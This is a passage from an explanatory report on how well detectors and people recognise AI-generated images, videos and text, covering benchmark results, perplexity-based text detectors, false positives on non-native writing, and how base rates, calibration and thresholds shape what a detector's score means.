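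| GPT-5-mini | Vision-language | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |

The averages hide a steady decline. Chrysidis and colleagues divided the images into six-month periods and found that every detector caught fewer fakes over time:

| Detector | Detection rate, early 2023 | Detection rate, late 2025 | Accuracy, early 2023 | Accuracy, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% | 74.2% | 54.0% |
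| BFree | 70.7% | 41.7% | not given | not given |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.2% | 62.2% | 75.4% | 65.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% | not given | not given |

False positive rates barely changed. By late 2025, RINE was flagging about 39% of generated images and 30% of genuine ones, so a flag was very weak evidence that an image was generated.

Some of the detectors' apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. The hand checks suggested that about one in eleven images labelled AI-generated was mislabelled, so even a perfect detector would have a detection rate of only around 91 percent. Gemma 3 also has an advantage because it helped assign the labels, although it could read the users' notes when it did so. Neither problem explains the decline unless the labels became much worse over time. Better generators are the most likely cause, as Chrysidis and colleagues conclude, but X users may also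 have become better at spotting and reporting well-made fakes.

Tests on new video generators give similar results. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 videos rather than collecting them online. They used seven recent generators, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, to match 271 genuine clips of people speaking in public. They then ran nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++. The best, GenD-PE, had an AUC of 0.70, and most others were near 0.5.

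On clips from Grok Imagine, a detector called Effort had an AUC of only 0.14, which means it could separate real and generated clips quite well but usually scored them the wrong way round. Reversing its results would have worked for Grok Imagine but not for HunyuanVideo 1.5, where its AUC was 0.69 on clips made from a written prompt. A checker with an unlabelled video would not know whether to reverse the result.

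### How well people recognise generated media

People do not do reliably better. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked visitors to a website to label portraits as real or AI-generated. The 165 users averaged 53.8 percent correct over 233 sessions of 20 pictures each, where guessing would give 50 percent. They correctly labelled 55.8 percent of the real pictures and 51.8 percent of the generated ones.

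Pavão made the test difficult on purpose by generating pictures in Midjourney v7 from captions of real photographs and keeping only the most realistic of several attempts. The result therefore applies to good fakes rather than typical ones, though people who want to deceive others also choose their best attempt. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26 to 87 percent. Users took 7.3 seconds on average, and correct answers outnumbered wrong ones only after about 15 seconds, which people scrolling through posts rarely spend on a picture.

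Shykula and colleagues showed muted five-second clips to an estimated 118 people, mostly technical students, who correctly identified 76.0 percent of the genuine clips and 52.6 percent of the generated ones. The viewers did better than chance on the generated clips, although the researchers call 52.6 percent near chance. They labelled 24 percent of the genuine clips fake, and guessing "fake" at that rate would have caught only 24 percent of the generated ones. Their balanced accuracy, the average of 76.0 and 52.6 percent, was 64 percent. GenD-PE also reaches about 64 percent at the threshold where its two error rates are equal.

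People and detectors seem to rely on different evidence. When the generator LTX 2.3 started from the first frame of a real video, viewers identified only 25.2 percent of the resulting clips as fake, about the same as the share of real clips they wrongly called fake. Three of the detectors had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on the same generator's clips. It may therefore be worth using both a detector and close inspection, even when a picture passes one of them.

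### Whether retraining can keep up

Chrysidis and colleagues measured the decline on X with detectors whose weights stayed fixed while the generators changed, so it does not show that detection is hopeless. Further training helped GenConViT considerably on the 2024 videos. Before this training, GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21 percent less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models than on other videos. Afterwards the gap was about 5 percent. But the training and test videos both dated from 2024, so these results do not show how long the gain would last.

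The best evidence for retraining comes from DF26, a collection with three types of scene. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on one type, official statements, using fakes from a single open-source generator, and tested it on the other two. The table gives its AUC on four commercial generators it had not trained on, and its average AUC over all ten combinations of generator and method in the collection.

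| Training fakes | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.665 | 0.710 | 0.766 | 0.883 | 0.760 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.968 | 0.699 | 0.956 | 0.931 | 0.823 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.885 | 0.506 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.766 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.747 | 0.655 | 0.730 | 0.743 | 0.723 |

Training on HunyuanVideo made the detector very good at recognising output from three commercial generators that were absent from its training data, so old training data explains much of the failure. However, training on Wan 2.2 made almost no difference on average, and training on LTX 2.3 made the detector worse. None of the three training sets improved its performance on Kling. Developers could not have known in advance that HunyuanVideo would help most, and they would face the same uncertainty with the next generator.

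Retraining also takes time and suitable examples, because someone has to notice the new fakes, identify them and collect enough of them. Chandra and colleagues suspect that they had too few images to retrain their image detectors properly. Licences can also restrict retraining. Shykula and colleagues reached the commercial generators through a platform that forbids training models on the output, so other researchers may use those clips only for testing.

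*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) proposes a system that changes as new fakes appear. This should shorten the delay but cannot remove it, since a detector needs examples of a new trace unless the traces from older fakes carry over. The delay also comes at a bad time, because AI-generated posts on X often peak just as new tools come out. A checker using a detector on the flood picture should therefore find out when its developers last updated it and which generators they included.

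## Recognising machine-written text

The flood post also has a caption, which a language model may have written even if the photograph came from a camera. Unlike a picture, a caption survives reposting intact, but it contains much less to examine. "Mill Street, Aldermere, yesterday afternoon" has five words, and the only forensic trace is the choice of those words. Text detectors therefore measure how closely that choice resembles what a language model would have written.

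### Word probabilities and perplexity

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detection with commercial models, gives an example in which the text so far is "President" and the next token is "Joe" with probability 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11. The program picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

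A detector can run the same calculation on a finished text and look up the probability of each word in it. The table shows this for two invented texts with invented probabilities, where each word counts as one token.

| Text | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The street is flooded | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/64 | 2.8 |
| The bakery is floating | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1/16,000 | 11.2 |

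Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model. For a text of *L* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_L,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_L)^(−1/*L*).

This is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8, for the first text and the fourth root of 16,000, or about 11.2, for the second. A perplexity of 2.8 means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, the same as in a choice between 2.8 equally likely words. Taking the root makes texts of different lengths comparable. Most programs work with the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log *p* over the tokens, because the product of the probabilities for a long text is too small to store.

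Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote a text, since generators favour probable words and people often don't. But the difference holds only on average. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to measure the perplexity of 200 texts. Human texts averaged 40.0 and machine texts 30.2, with standard deviations of 19.3 and 12.2, so the two groups overlapped heavily.

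Perplexity also depends on the subject. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this "the capybara problem". If someone asks a model for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer is predictable to anyone who knows the request. A detector has only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are a very surprising pair, so the high perplexity wrongly suggests a human writer. When a person writes out a familiar formula, the low perplexity wrongly suggests a machine.

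### DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars

Three well-known detectors compare a text's probability with a baseline specific to that text. None of them needs training on examples of human and machine writing.

DetectGPT, which Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, introduced, compares the text with slightly altered versions of itself. A program blanks out pairs of words until 15 percent of the words are gone, and a second model fills the gaps. After 100 such rewrites, the detector calculates

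*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − average of log *p*(*x̃*),

where *x* is the original text and *x̃* a rewrite, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities. Suppose a paragraph has a log probability of −200 and its rewrites average −212, with a standard deviation of 4. The score is 3. If another paragraph has −240 and its rewrites average −241, with the same standard deviation, the score is only 0.25.

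DetectGPT assumes that text generated by a model lies near a local peak of that model's probability, so almost any small change makes it less likely. A person's text need not lie near a peak, so a change may raise or lower its probability. Mitchell and colleagues call this a difference in curvature. On news articles from five generators, DetectGPT had an average AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for plain log probability.

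In those tests, the model that wrote the text also calculated the probabilities. Someone checking the flood caption would not know which model to use. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that DetectGPT's average AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.87 when a different model calculated the probabilities, and was only 0.72 on texts from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Their own method, Fast-DetectGPT, leaves the text as it is. At each position, it compares the word in the text with the other words the model might have put there, always after the same preceding words:

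*d*(*x*) = (log *p*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability when the word at each position is drawn at random from the model's predictions. One run of the model gives all these predictions at once, whereas DetectGPT has to run it again for every rewrite. In a speed test, this cut the time from about 22 hours to 4 minutes. The average AUC on ChatGPT and GPT-4 texts was 0.93. Machine texts typically scored around 3 and human texts close to 0.

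A simple case shows why length matters. Suppose that at every position the model gives one word a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each. The log probabilities are −0.69 and −1.39, with a mean of −1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.35. A text that always uses the most likely word is 0.35 above the mean at each position, so its total after *n* words is 0.35*n* above the mean total. Dividing by the standard deviation of the total, 0.35√*n*, gives a score of √*n*. The score is 10 for a text of 100 words but only 2.2 for a five-word caption, even though both use the most likely word at every position.

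Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, uses two closely related models. If *q* and *p* are the probabilities that the two models give at each position *i*, the score is

*B* = Σᵢ log *q*(*x*ᵢ) / Σᵢ Σᵥ *p*ᵢ(*v*) log *q*ᵢ(*v*),

where *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. The top line measures how surprising the text is to the model *q*. The bottom line measures how surprising it would be on average if the model *p* had chosen each word. An odd subject raises both, so the ratio stays fairly steady. Fast-DetectGPT makes a similar comparison but subtracts the expected value instead of dividing by it.

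A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. The capybara text had a Binoculars score of 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, even though its perplexity was higher than the average for human texts. On news, stories and student essays, Binoculars detected over 90 percent of ChatGPT texts at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent.

All these scores measure how likely a language model is to produce a text, but people sometimes write text that a model would be likely to produce. The US Constitution appears so often in training data that models can predict its wording, and it scored 0.76. Binoculars flagged three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried. A caption that repeats a stock phrase might also look machine-written because its wording is predictable.

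### Trained classifiers and cues a reader can see

Trained text classifiers, like trained image detectors, learn from labelled examples. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early one along with Grover, a model built to write news articles from a headline. The researchers found that the best detector of Grover's articles was a version of Grover trained to detect them, which reached 92 percent accuracy. The best other detectors reached 73 percent.

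Mitchell and colleagues point out that a classifier trained to detect machine-written text tends to overfit to the topics in its training data, and that developers have to train a new one for each new generator. Probability-based methods don't need this training, but they fail if the probabilities the generator assigns to words differ too much from those of the scoring model.

Readers can look for signs that many people associate with language models, such as sentences that open with "Additionally" or "Furthermore", verbs turned into abstract nouns, frequent hedging and sentences of similar length. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) gave a program more than 60 countable features of style. The most useful were the density of typical AI phrases and how much perplexity varied from sentence to sentence.

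Such cues are useful because an editor can point to the phrases and a writer can dispute them, which neither can do with a detector's score of 0.73. But plenty of people write this way, and a model will write differently if the user asks it to. A five-word caption is also too short to contain most of these cues.

### Tests on longer texts, from RAID to ARB

By 2024 many detector developers were advertising accuracies of 99 percent or more, usually from tests on their own data. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a shared test with over 6 million machine-written texts from 11 models, covering eight kinds of writing. The researchers also altered the texts in 11 ways and varied how the models picked words. Unfamiliar generators and simple changes in how a model picked words easily caused errors in all 12 detectors tested, four of them closed-source. RAID's generators are now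 old, but later researchers still use its texts.

Baidya and colleagues compared the main types of detector in March 2026. They used answers to questions, written by people and by either ChatGPT or Mistral-7B, a small open model. Because models tend to write longer answers, they matched each human answer with a machine answer of similar length. Five trained classifiers had AUCs of at least 0.994 on new texts from the collection they were trained on, and the program that counted features of style did about as well. Perplexity alone gave an AUC of about 0.91. Asking a chatbot who wrote the text gave 0.91 at best, with GPT-4o-mini.

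None of the detectors stayed accurate across all the generators and subjects. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, put the losses in that benchmark at between 0.05 and 0.30 AUC, depending on the type of detector. A trained classifier is therefore reasonable for sorting texts that resemble its training data, but few checkers can be sure that their texts do.

Perrone and Romano's own test covers a more common situation, in which a person writes a draft and a model rewrites it. The test used 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words from news articles, stories and web pages. For each one, four open models each wrote a new text on the same topic, rewrote the human text, and rewrote their own new text. The table shows the share of texts that each of three detectors flagged when the threshold allowed 1 percent false positives on the human originals.

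| Detector | Model wrote the text | Model rewrote a human text | Model rewrote its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 30.8% | 78.3% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 15.1% | 83.0% |
| RADAR (trained classifier) | 66.8% | 12.2% | not given |

Two older trained classifiers flagged less than 3 percent of every kind of text. The generators had only 3 to 9 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for large commercial models, but the contrast between the columns is still informative. Rewriting alone cannot explain the low figures in the middle column, because the detectors still found most of the machine texts that a model had rewritten. The figures are probably low because the rewritten human texts kept the names, facts and order of ideas that a person had chosen, which the scoring models still rated as improbable.

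Whether a detector should flag text that AI has rewritten depends on why someone is checking. A teacher who forbids any use of AI would count 15 percent as a failure. An editor who only wants to know whether a reporter gathered the facts might prefer that the detector ignore the rewriting, so a single "AI-written" score cannot serve both.

### When altering or rewriting a text changes its score

Most robustness tests alter the machine-written texts and compare them with unaltered human ones. But people also run their writing through grammar checkers and copy it between programs, which can change spacing or add invisible characters. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) therefore applied the same alterations to both groups. They tested nine detectors on texts from two collections, RAID and DetectRL.

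Detector tests usually alter only the machine-written texts, which can be misleading. In one test on RAID's texts, a simple detector based on average log probability had an AUC of 0.75 before any alteration. The AUC rose to 0.996 when only the machine texts contained invisible characters, because the detector was separating altered texts from unaltered ones. When both groups contained the characters, the AUC fell to 0.58.

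An innocent writer could face serious consequences. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of unaltered human texts, this detector flagged 98 percent of the altered human texts from RAID and all 1,440 from DetectRL. Binoculars flagged 62 percent of the RAID texts and 31 percent of the DetectRL texts. Across both collections, 31 combinations of detector and alteration had seemed to improve detection by a statistically significant amount, but none of those gains remained when the researchers altered the human texts too.

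Shill and Nandi fixed this problem simply by stripping out the invisible characters, which returned the false positive rate on RAID's texts to 1 percent. Anyone using a text detector should remove these characters first, or at least find out whether the tool does so.

Paraphrasing by a model has less predictable effects and sometimes makes machine text easier to flag. Shill and Nandi found that a paraphrasing program called DIPPER raised the AUC of five of the nine detectors, including Binoculars, which rose from 0.85 to 0.94. Yet at the strict threshold, Binoculars' detection rate fell from 74 to 68 percent, and the other eight detectors also caught fewer texts. Both changes were possible because paraphrasing made the machine texts' scores more alike. Many low scores rose above those of typical human texts, which increased the AUC, while some of the highest scores fell below the threshold.

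*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) provides a clearer case, using 92 passages from US federal agencies. One model rewrote each passage in a deliberately stereotyped AI style, full of connectives and noun phrases, and another then rewrote these drafts to sound more human. At a threshold with a 5 percent false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 8 percent of the stereotyped drafts and 20 percent of the supposedly humanised ones. Its AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.69.

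The low starting point matters more than the rise, because Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars were close to guessing on text whose stereotyped style a reader would probably have noticed. On the drafts from two models released in 2026, their AUCs were 0.37 and 0.39, which is worse than guessing. Jev, a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question, did much better when asked who had produced the text, with an AUC of 0.94 on all the drafts. However, at a threshold of 0.5, it labelled 24 percent of the human originals as AI.

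Creanga and Dinu's figures don't quite support their claim that rewriting made machine text easier to detect. After a model had rewritten the texts three times to make them "sound more human", a trained classifier caught 95 percent of them, down from 100 percent. The researchers conclude that the rewritten texts were less like human writing than before because their verbs were more varied. The number of different verbs divided by the total number of verbs rose from 0.77 to 0.92, compared with 0.57 in human texts. But the rewritten texts contained only about 18 verbs on average, compared with 62 in the human ones, and a short text repeats fewer words whoever writes it.

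Which model wrote a text often affects detection more than any alteration to the text. Shill and Nandi found this for eight of the nine detectors they tested. Creanga and Dinu measured an AUC of just 0.22 for the detector Binoculars on a sample written mostly by Bloomz, an older open model, although Hans and colleagues had good results with ChatGPT texts from the same collection.

### Short posts and mixed authorship

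The tests so far mostly used paragraphs or whole articles. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate dropped from 72 to 32 percent, while its false positive rate stayed at 1 percent. Binoculars was stable. RADAR's detection rate rose from 24 to 74 percent, but it also flagged 61 percent of the human texts at that length.

Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, tested posts much closer to the flood caption. They collected 3,000 human posts about nine disasters, including Hurricane Harvey and an earthquake in Mexico, and made three more versions of each:

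- A model corrected the spelling and grammar of the human post and changed nothing else.
- A model wrote a new post from a list of the facts in the original, such as "Event: earthquake" and "Reported deaths: 82".
- A model added a touch of fear, sadness, anger or hope to that new post.

The researchers counted the original and the proofread version as human and the other two as machine-written. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model they had trained further on real disaster posts. They tested 14 combinations of detection method and scoring model, using Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and direct questioning of a chatbot. The AUCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. At thresholds meant to allow 5 percent false positives, the best combination caught 3.6 percent of the machine-written posts and flagged 5.5 percent of the human ones.

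OSM-Det, a detector designed for social media, flagged 39.0 percent of the machine-written posts and 37.8 percent of the human-written ones. Retraining part of it on posts about other disasters raised its AUC from 0.52 to 0.82, although much of that gain came from accidental formatting differences between the human and machine posts.

This test was hard partly because the generator had learned to imitate this kind of post, and partly because of the posts themselves. In 7 percent of the sets, the machine-written post was identical to the proofread human one, so no detector that examines only the text can label both correctly. If two people report that an earthquake has killed 82 people in the Philippines, they may well use the same words, and so may a model.

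Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, give a mathematical account of this problem. Even a text written entirely by a model contains stretches that a person might equally have written, such as "Thank you for your letter". Let *α* be the share of such stretches and *δ* the distance between the human and machine distributions of sentences, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate. If the sentences are independent, the number that even the best possible detector needs to reach an AUC of *ε* grows at least in proportion to

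ln(1 / (1 − *ε*)) / ((1 − *α*)² *δ*²).

If half the text is human-like, the detector needs four times as many sentences as it would if none of it were. Roughly the same calculation applies to a text that a person and a model wrote together. The flood caption isn't a full sentence, so it gives a detector almost no evidence.

Mixed authorship also makes it unclear what counts as a mistake. A resident of Aldermere might ask a model to correct the spelling in an accurate warning. Shill and Nandi cite an earlier study in which one detector flagged 7 percent of human texts before a model lightly edited them and 41 percent afterwards. A platform that automatically removed flagged posts could therefore lose genuine reports during a flood, when they are most useful.

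### False positives on non-native and formal writing

People who write in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, which give their texts low perplexity. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested whether detectors mistake such writing for a machine's. They ran seven widely used detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders.

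The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a later thesis by Liang, reports an average false positive rate of 61 percent on the 91 TOEFL essays. At least one detector flagged 89 of them, and all seven flagged the same 18, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

The researchers then tested whether vocabulary was the cause by changing it. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made the word choices more like a native speaker's, and flagged more of the American essays after it simplified the word choices. Perversely, the TOEFL essays looked more human to the detectors once a model had edited them. The sample was small and came from a single Chinese education website, but this experiment makes it unlikely that the result was an accident.

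Not every later detector has the same bias. Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on essays from a website where learners of English ask for corrections. It correctly classified 99.67 percent of them as human, and did equally well on versions with corrected grammar. Binoculars compares a text's perplexity with a baseline, which may have helped because simple writing lowers both. But they used different essays and a cautious threshold, so their result doesn't show that other detectors have improved, or that Binoculars would be equally fair on short posts.

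Creanga and Dinu found a similar problem with formal writing. At its default threshold of 0.5, their trained classifier flagged 76 percent of human-written research abstracts, while casual Reddit posts looked clearly different from machine text. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed the false positives but cut the detection rate to 1.2 percent. A detector with a low average false positive rate can therefore still have a very high one for a particular group of writers. Before relying on a detector, a checker should ask whether its developers tested it on the kind of human writing in question.

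### Why style cannot show that a text is false

Even a detector that identified machine-written captions perfectly could not tell us whether the street in Aldermere had flooded. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, give the best-known argument for separating the question of whether a machine wrote a text from the question of whether the text is true. Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style.

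Research on human liars shows that people tend to write differently when they deceive, so a program can sometimes find false statements from style alone. A language model's style doesn't change in this way, because it produces the next word by the same process whether the resulting sentence is true or false, and whatever the user intends to do with it. Style can reveal that a model wrote a text, but it won't separate the texts of honest and dishonest people who use the same model.

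To test this, Schuster and colleagues used Grover to add short answers to questions at the end of real news articles. For example, when the question was where the police had stopped a suspect, Grover generated "2 blocks from the U.S. Capitol." People labelled the answers true or false, and the researchers trained Grover's detector to distinguish the true ones from the false ones. They also made false articles by adding and removing the word "not" in human-written ones. For comparison, they trained the detector to recognise machine-written text, whether or not it was true.

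| What the detector had to decide | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Did a model add one sentence to this human-written article? | 95% |
| Did a model or a person write this answer? | 83% |
| Is this model-written answer true or false? | 71% |
| Has someone reversed two statements in this article? | 53% |
| Has someone reversed ten statements in this article? | 65% |

The 71 percent may be less of a success than it looks, because always giving the more common answer would have scored 51 percent. A simple program that used only the length of the text reached 56 percent, because the false answers were longer on average. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62 percent.

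Two volunteers tried the same task on about 100 examples. One worked from the text alone and scored an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The other could look things up and scored 0.84. Two people are far too few for a precise comparison, but the higher score with outside information is unsurprising, since a sentence saying where police stopped a suspect doesn't contain the evidence needed to check it.

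The models in this experiment are very old, and Schuster and colleagues discarded 29 percent of the generated answers as nonsense. Newer models write more consistently, so their style probably gives even fewer clues that a statement is false, although the experiment can't confirm that. The argument requires only that a model write true and false statements in the same way, however good the model is.

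Machine origin can be useful evidence that a post is false if most machine-written posts on the platform are false. That may be the case in a spam campaign where one program writes all the posts. The evidence weakens as more honest people use models to write, correct or translate, and a checker would need to know what share of machine-written posts are currently false to judge how much weight to give a flag.

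Suppose a resident gives a model the correct street and date for a flood photograph and asks for a short caption. Someone else gives it the same street and date for a photograph taken in another town six years ago. The model could return "Mill Street, Aldermere, yesterday afternoon" both times. The two captions would have the same perplexity and the same score on every detector in this section, although only the first is true of its picture. If a person had typed the false caption, a correct verdict of "human" would not make it more reliable.

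## Deciding what a detector's score means

A checker who uploads the Mill Street picture to a detection website might get the result "99% likely AI". That number is a score on the detector's own scale, and it usually differs from the chance that the picture is fake. To estimate that chance, the checker also needs to know how common fakes are among the pictures being tested and how the detector performs on pictures like this one.

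### How the base rate changes the meaning of a flag

If a detector has a detection rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, and 100 of 10,000 images are generated, it will flag 90 of the generated images and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15 percent, are correct. Most flags are wrong, even though the detector seldom errs on a genuine image, because there are 99 genuine images for every generated one.

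If half of the images are generated, the same detector's flags are right 95 percent of the time:

| Generated images in 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Generated images among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 of 9,415 (0.1%) |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 200 of 7,800 (2.6%) |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 500 of 5,250 (9.5%) |

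The middle row is closest to the earlier estimate for a newsroom's doubtful pictures, of which perhaps a fifth might be edited or generated.

A shorter way to do this calculation uses odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (detection rate / false positive rate).

Here the ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. With 1 fake for every 99 genuine images, a flag changes the odds that an image is fake from 1:99 to 18:99, which is again a probability of about 15 percent. The ratio measures how strongly a flag indicates a fake, and a flag with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

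The right base rate is the one for the group the picture came from. The top row might apply to a platform that scans every upload, and the bottom row to a checker who looks only at posts from an account known for generated pictures. A newsroom can estimate its own rate from old cases it settled by other means, such as finding the original photograph.

Published detectors do much worse than this invented one on the kinds of pictures courts receive. *A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence* (McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset of 720 authentic surveillance frames, dashcam stills and consumer photographs, and 785 fakes in the same styles. In 349 of the fakes, a generative tool changed the conditions of the scene, such as the weather. In another 301, it changed one element, such as a person, a traffic light or visible damage. The other 135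 are wholly generated.

The researchers ran four detectors with their published weights and default thresholds. The last column applies the same error rates to a collection in which 1 percent of the images are fake.

| Detector | AUC | Detection rate | False positive rate | Flags correct in the corpus | Flags correct if 1% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 0.674 | 46.9% | 22.4% | 69.6% | 2.1% |
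| UFD | 0.643 | 33.6% | 16.8% | 68.6% | 2.0% |
| CNNSpot | 0.639 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 50.0% | About 1% |
| DRCT | 0.621 | 23.8% | 14.1% | 64.7% | 1.7% |

D3's 70 percent looks respectable only because 52 percent of the corpus is fake. Its flags have a likelihood ratio of about 2, so a flag roughly doubles the odds that an image is fake, whatever those odds were before. That ratio is an average over different kinds of picture. D3's AUC was 0.78 on consumer photographs and 0.69 on surveillance frames, but only 0.55 on dashcam stills, so a flag on a dashcam image would raise the odds less.

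### Calibration

A detector's score is calibrated if it matches how often items with that score turn out to be fake. To test this, a newsroom could collect 200 pictures that scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and whose origin it later established by other means. If about 180 were fake, scores in that range are calibrated for the newsroom's pictures. If only 120 were fake, a picture from that newsroom with a score of 0.9 has about a 60 percent chance of being fake.

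Calibration depends on the base rate too. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on a collection that is half fake, and a checker uses it on a collection where the share of fakes is *π*. If nothing else about the pictures differs, the odds that a picture with score *s* is fake are

*s* / (1 − *s*) × *π* / (1 − *π*).

"99% likely AI" can mean an even chance that a picture is fake, even when the developer calibrated the detector perfectly. If the detector was calibrated on equal numbers of real and fake pictures, a fake is 99 times as likely as a real picture to score 0.99. When a fifth of the pictures a checker sees are fake, a picture with that score has a 96 percent chance of being fake. The chance falls to 50 percent when 1 percent are fake, and to 9 percent when one in a thousand is fake.

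The pictures also differ in practice, and the formula cannot correct for that. McConvey and colleagues included some fakes that a person had refined by hand with Photoshop and ChatGPT. D3 gave the Photoshop edits very low scores, as low as 0.04. Someone who read that score as a 4 percent chance of manipulation would have been badly misled.

Developers can recalibrate a detector by fitting its scores to known outcomes, so that an old score of 0.9 might become 0.6. This usually doesn't change the order of the pictures, so the AUC stays the same. The new scores are reliable only for pictures similar to those used for the fitting. The models in the Deepfake Detection Challenge needed recalibration for internet clips.

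### Choosing a threshold

With a calibrated probability *p*, the threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Flagging an item has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *F* is the cost of accusing a genuine one. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, where *M* is the cost of missing a fake. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed fake, the threshold is 0.9. If a flag only leads someone to spend ten minutes looking for an earlier copy, while a missed fake could reach the front page, a threshold of 0.1 may make sense. A newsroom can use the low threshold to decide what to examine and the high one to decide what it may mention in print.

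Default thresholds often fit neither purpose. CNNSpot ranked the court-style images about as well as UFD, but its figures imply that it flagged only 2 of the 785 fakes and 2 of the 720 authentic images, because almost every score fell below its threshold. In their study of "humanised" text from US federal agencies, Wang and colleagues similarly found that Binoculars' official threshold flagged almost no AI text in their development data. Jev, by contrast, flagged many human texts at a threshold of 0.5.

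Wang and colleagues therefore set a new threshold for each detector at a 5 percent false positive rate. At that setting, Jev caught 57 percent of the humanised texts. But they chose the threshold using the same 92 human texts on which they measured the result, and they warn that such figures do not describe performance in use. The sample is also small, since five percent of 92 is only four or five texts. If a detector wrongly flags 4 of 92, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. In the example with 100 generated images in 10,000, between about 8 and 31 percent of flags would then be correct.

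A checker can set a threshold in the same way, using genuine pictures of similar scenes from the same platform. To allow 1 percent false positives, the checker picks the score that only 1 percent of these pictures exceed. This takes many pictures, because with 100 the threshold depends on a single one. The checker should then test the threshold on another set of pictures.

### Questions to ask about a benchmark result

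The error rates in these calculations come from benchmarks, so they are only as reliable as the benchmark is similar to the item being examined. *ForensicHub* shows how much detectors' results depend on the generators. Du and colleagues trained nine detector designs on a collection called DiffusionForensics and tested them on images from eight generators in another collection. Four of the designs were meant for generated images and five for edited photographs. The table gives the AUCs for seven of them.

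| Design | Intended for | Same collection as training | GLIDE | Midjourney | Average of eight generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualNet | Generated images | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| HiFiNet | Generated images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| UFD | Generated images | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Synthbuster | Generated images | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| IML-ViT | Edited photographs | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
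| TruFor | Edited photographs | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| CAT-Net | Edited photographs | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

GLIDE is a diffusion model similar to those in the training collection, which probably explains the high scores on its images. A test on "unseen generators" can therefore be easy or hard. A checker should look for separate results for each generator in current use, since the average hides the fact that UFD performed close to chance on Midjourney images.

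The bottom three rows help show whether detectors work across different kinds of fake. Designs intended for edited photographs did about as well on generated images as the specialised designs, and IML-ViT had the best average of all. But Du and colleagues had first retrained them on generated images, so the result shows that a design can be reused and doesn't justify running a published edit detector on a wholly generated picture. In DailyBench, training on generated images helped little with detecting edits, so what a network has learned may transfer poorly even when its design can be reused.

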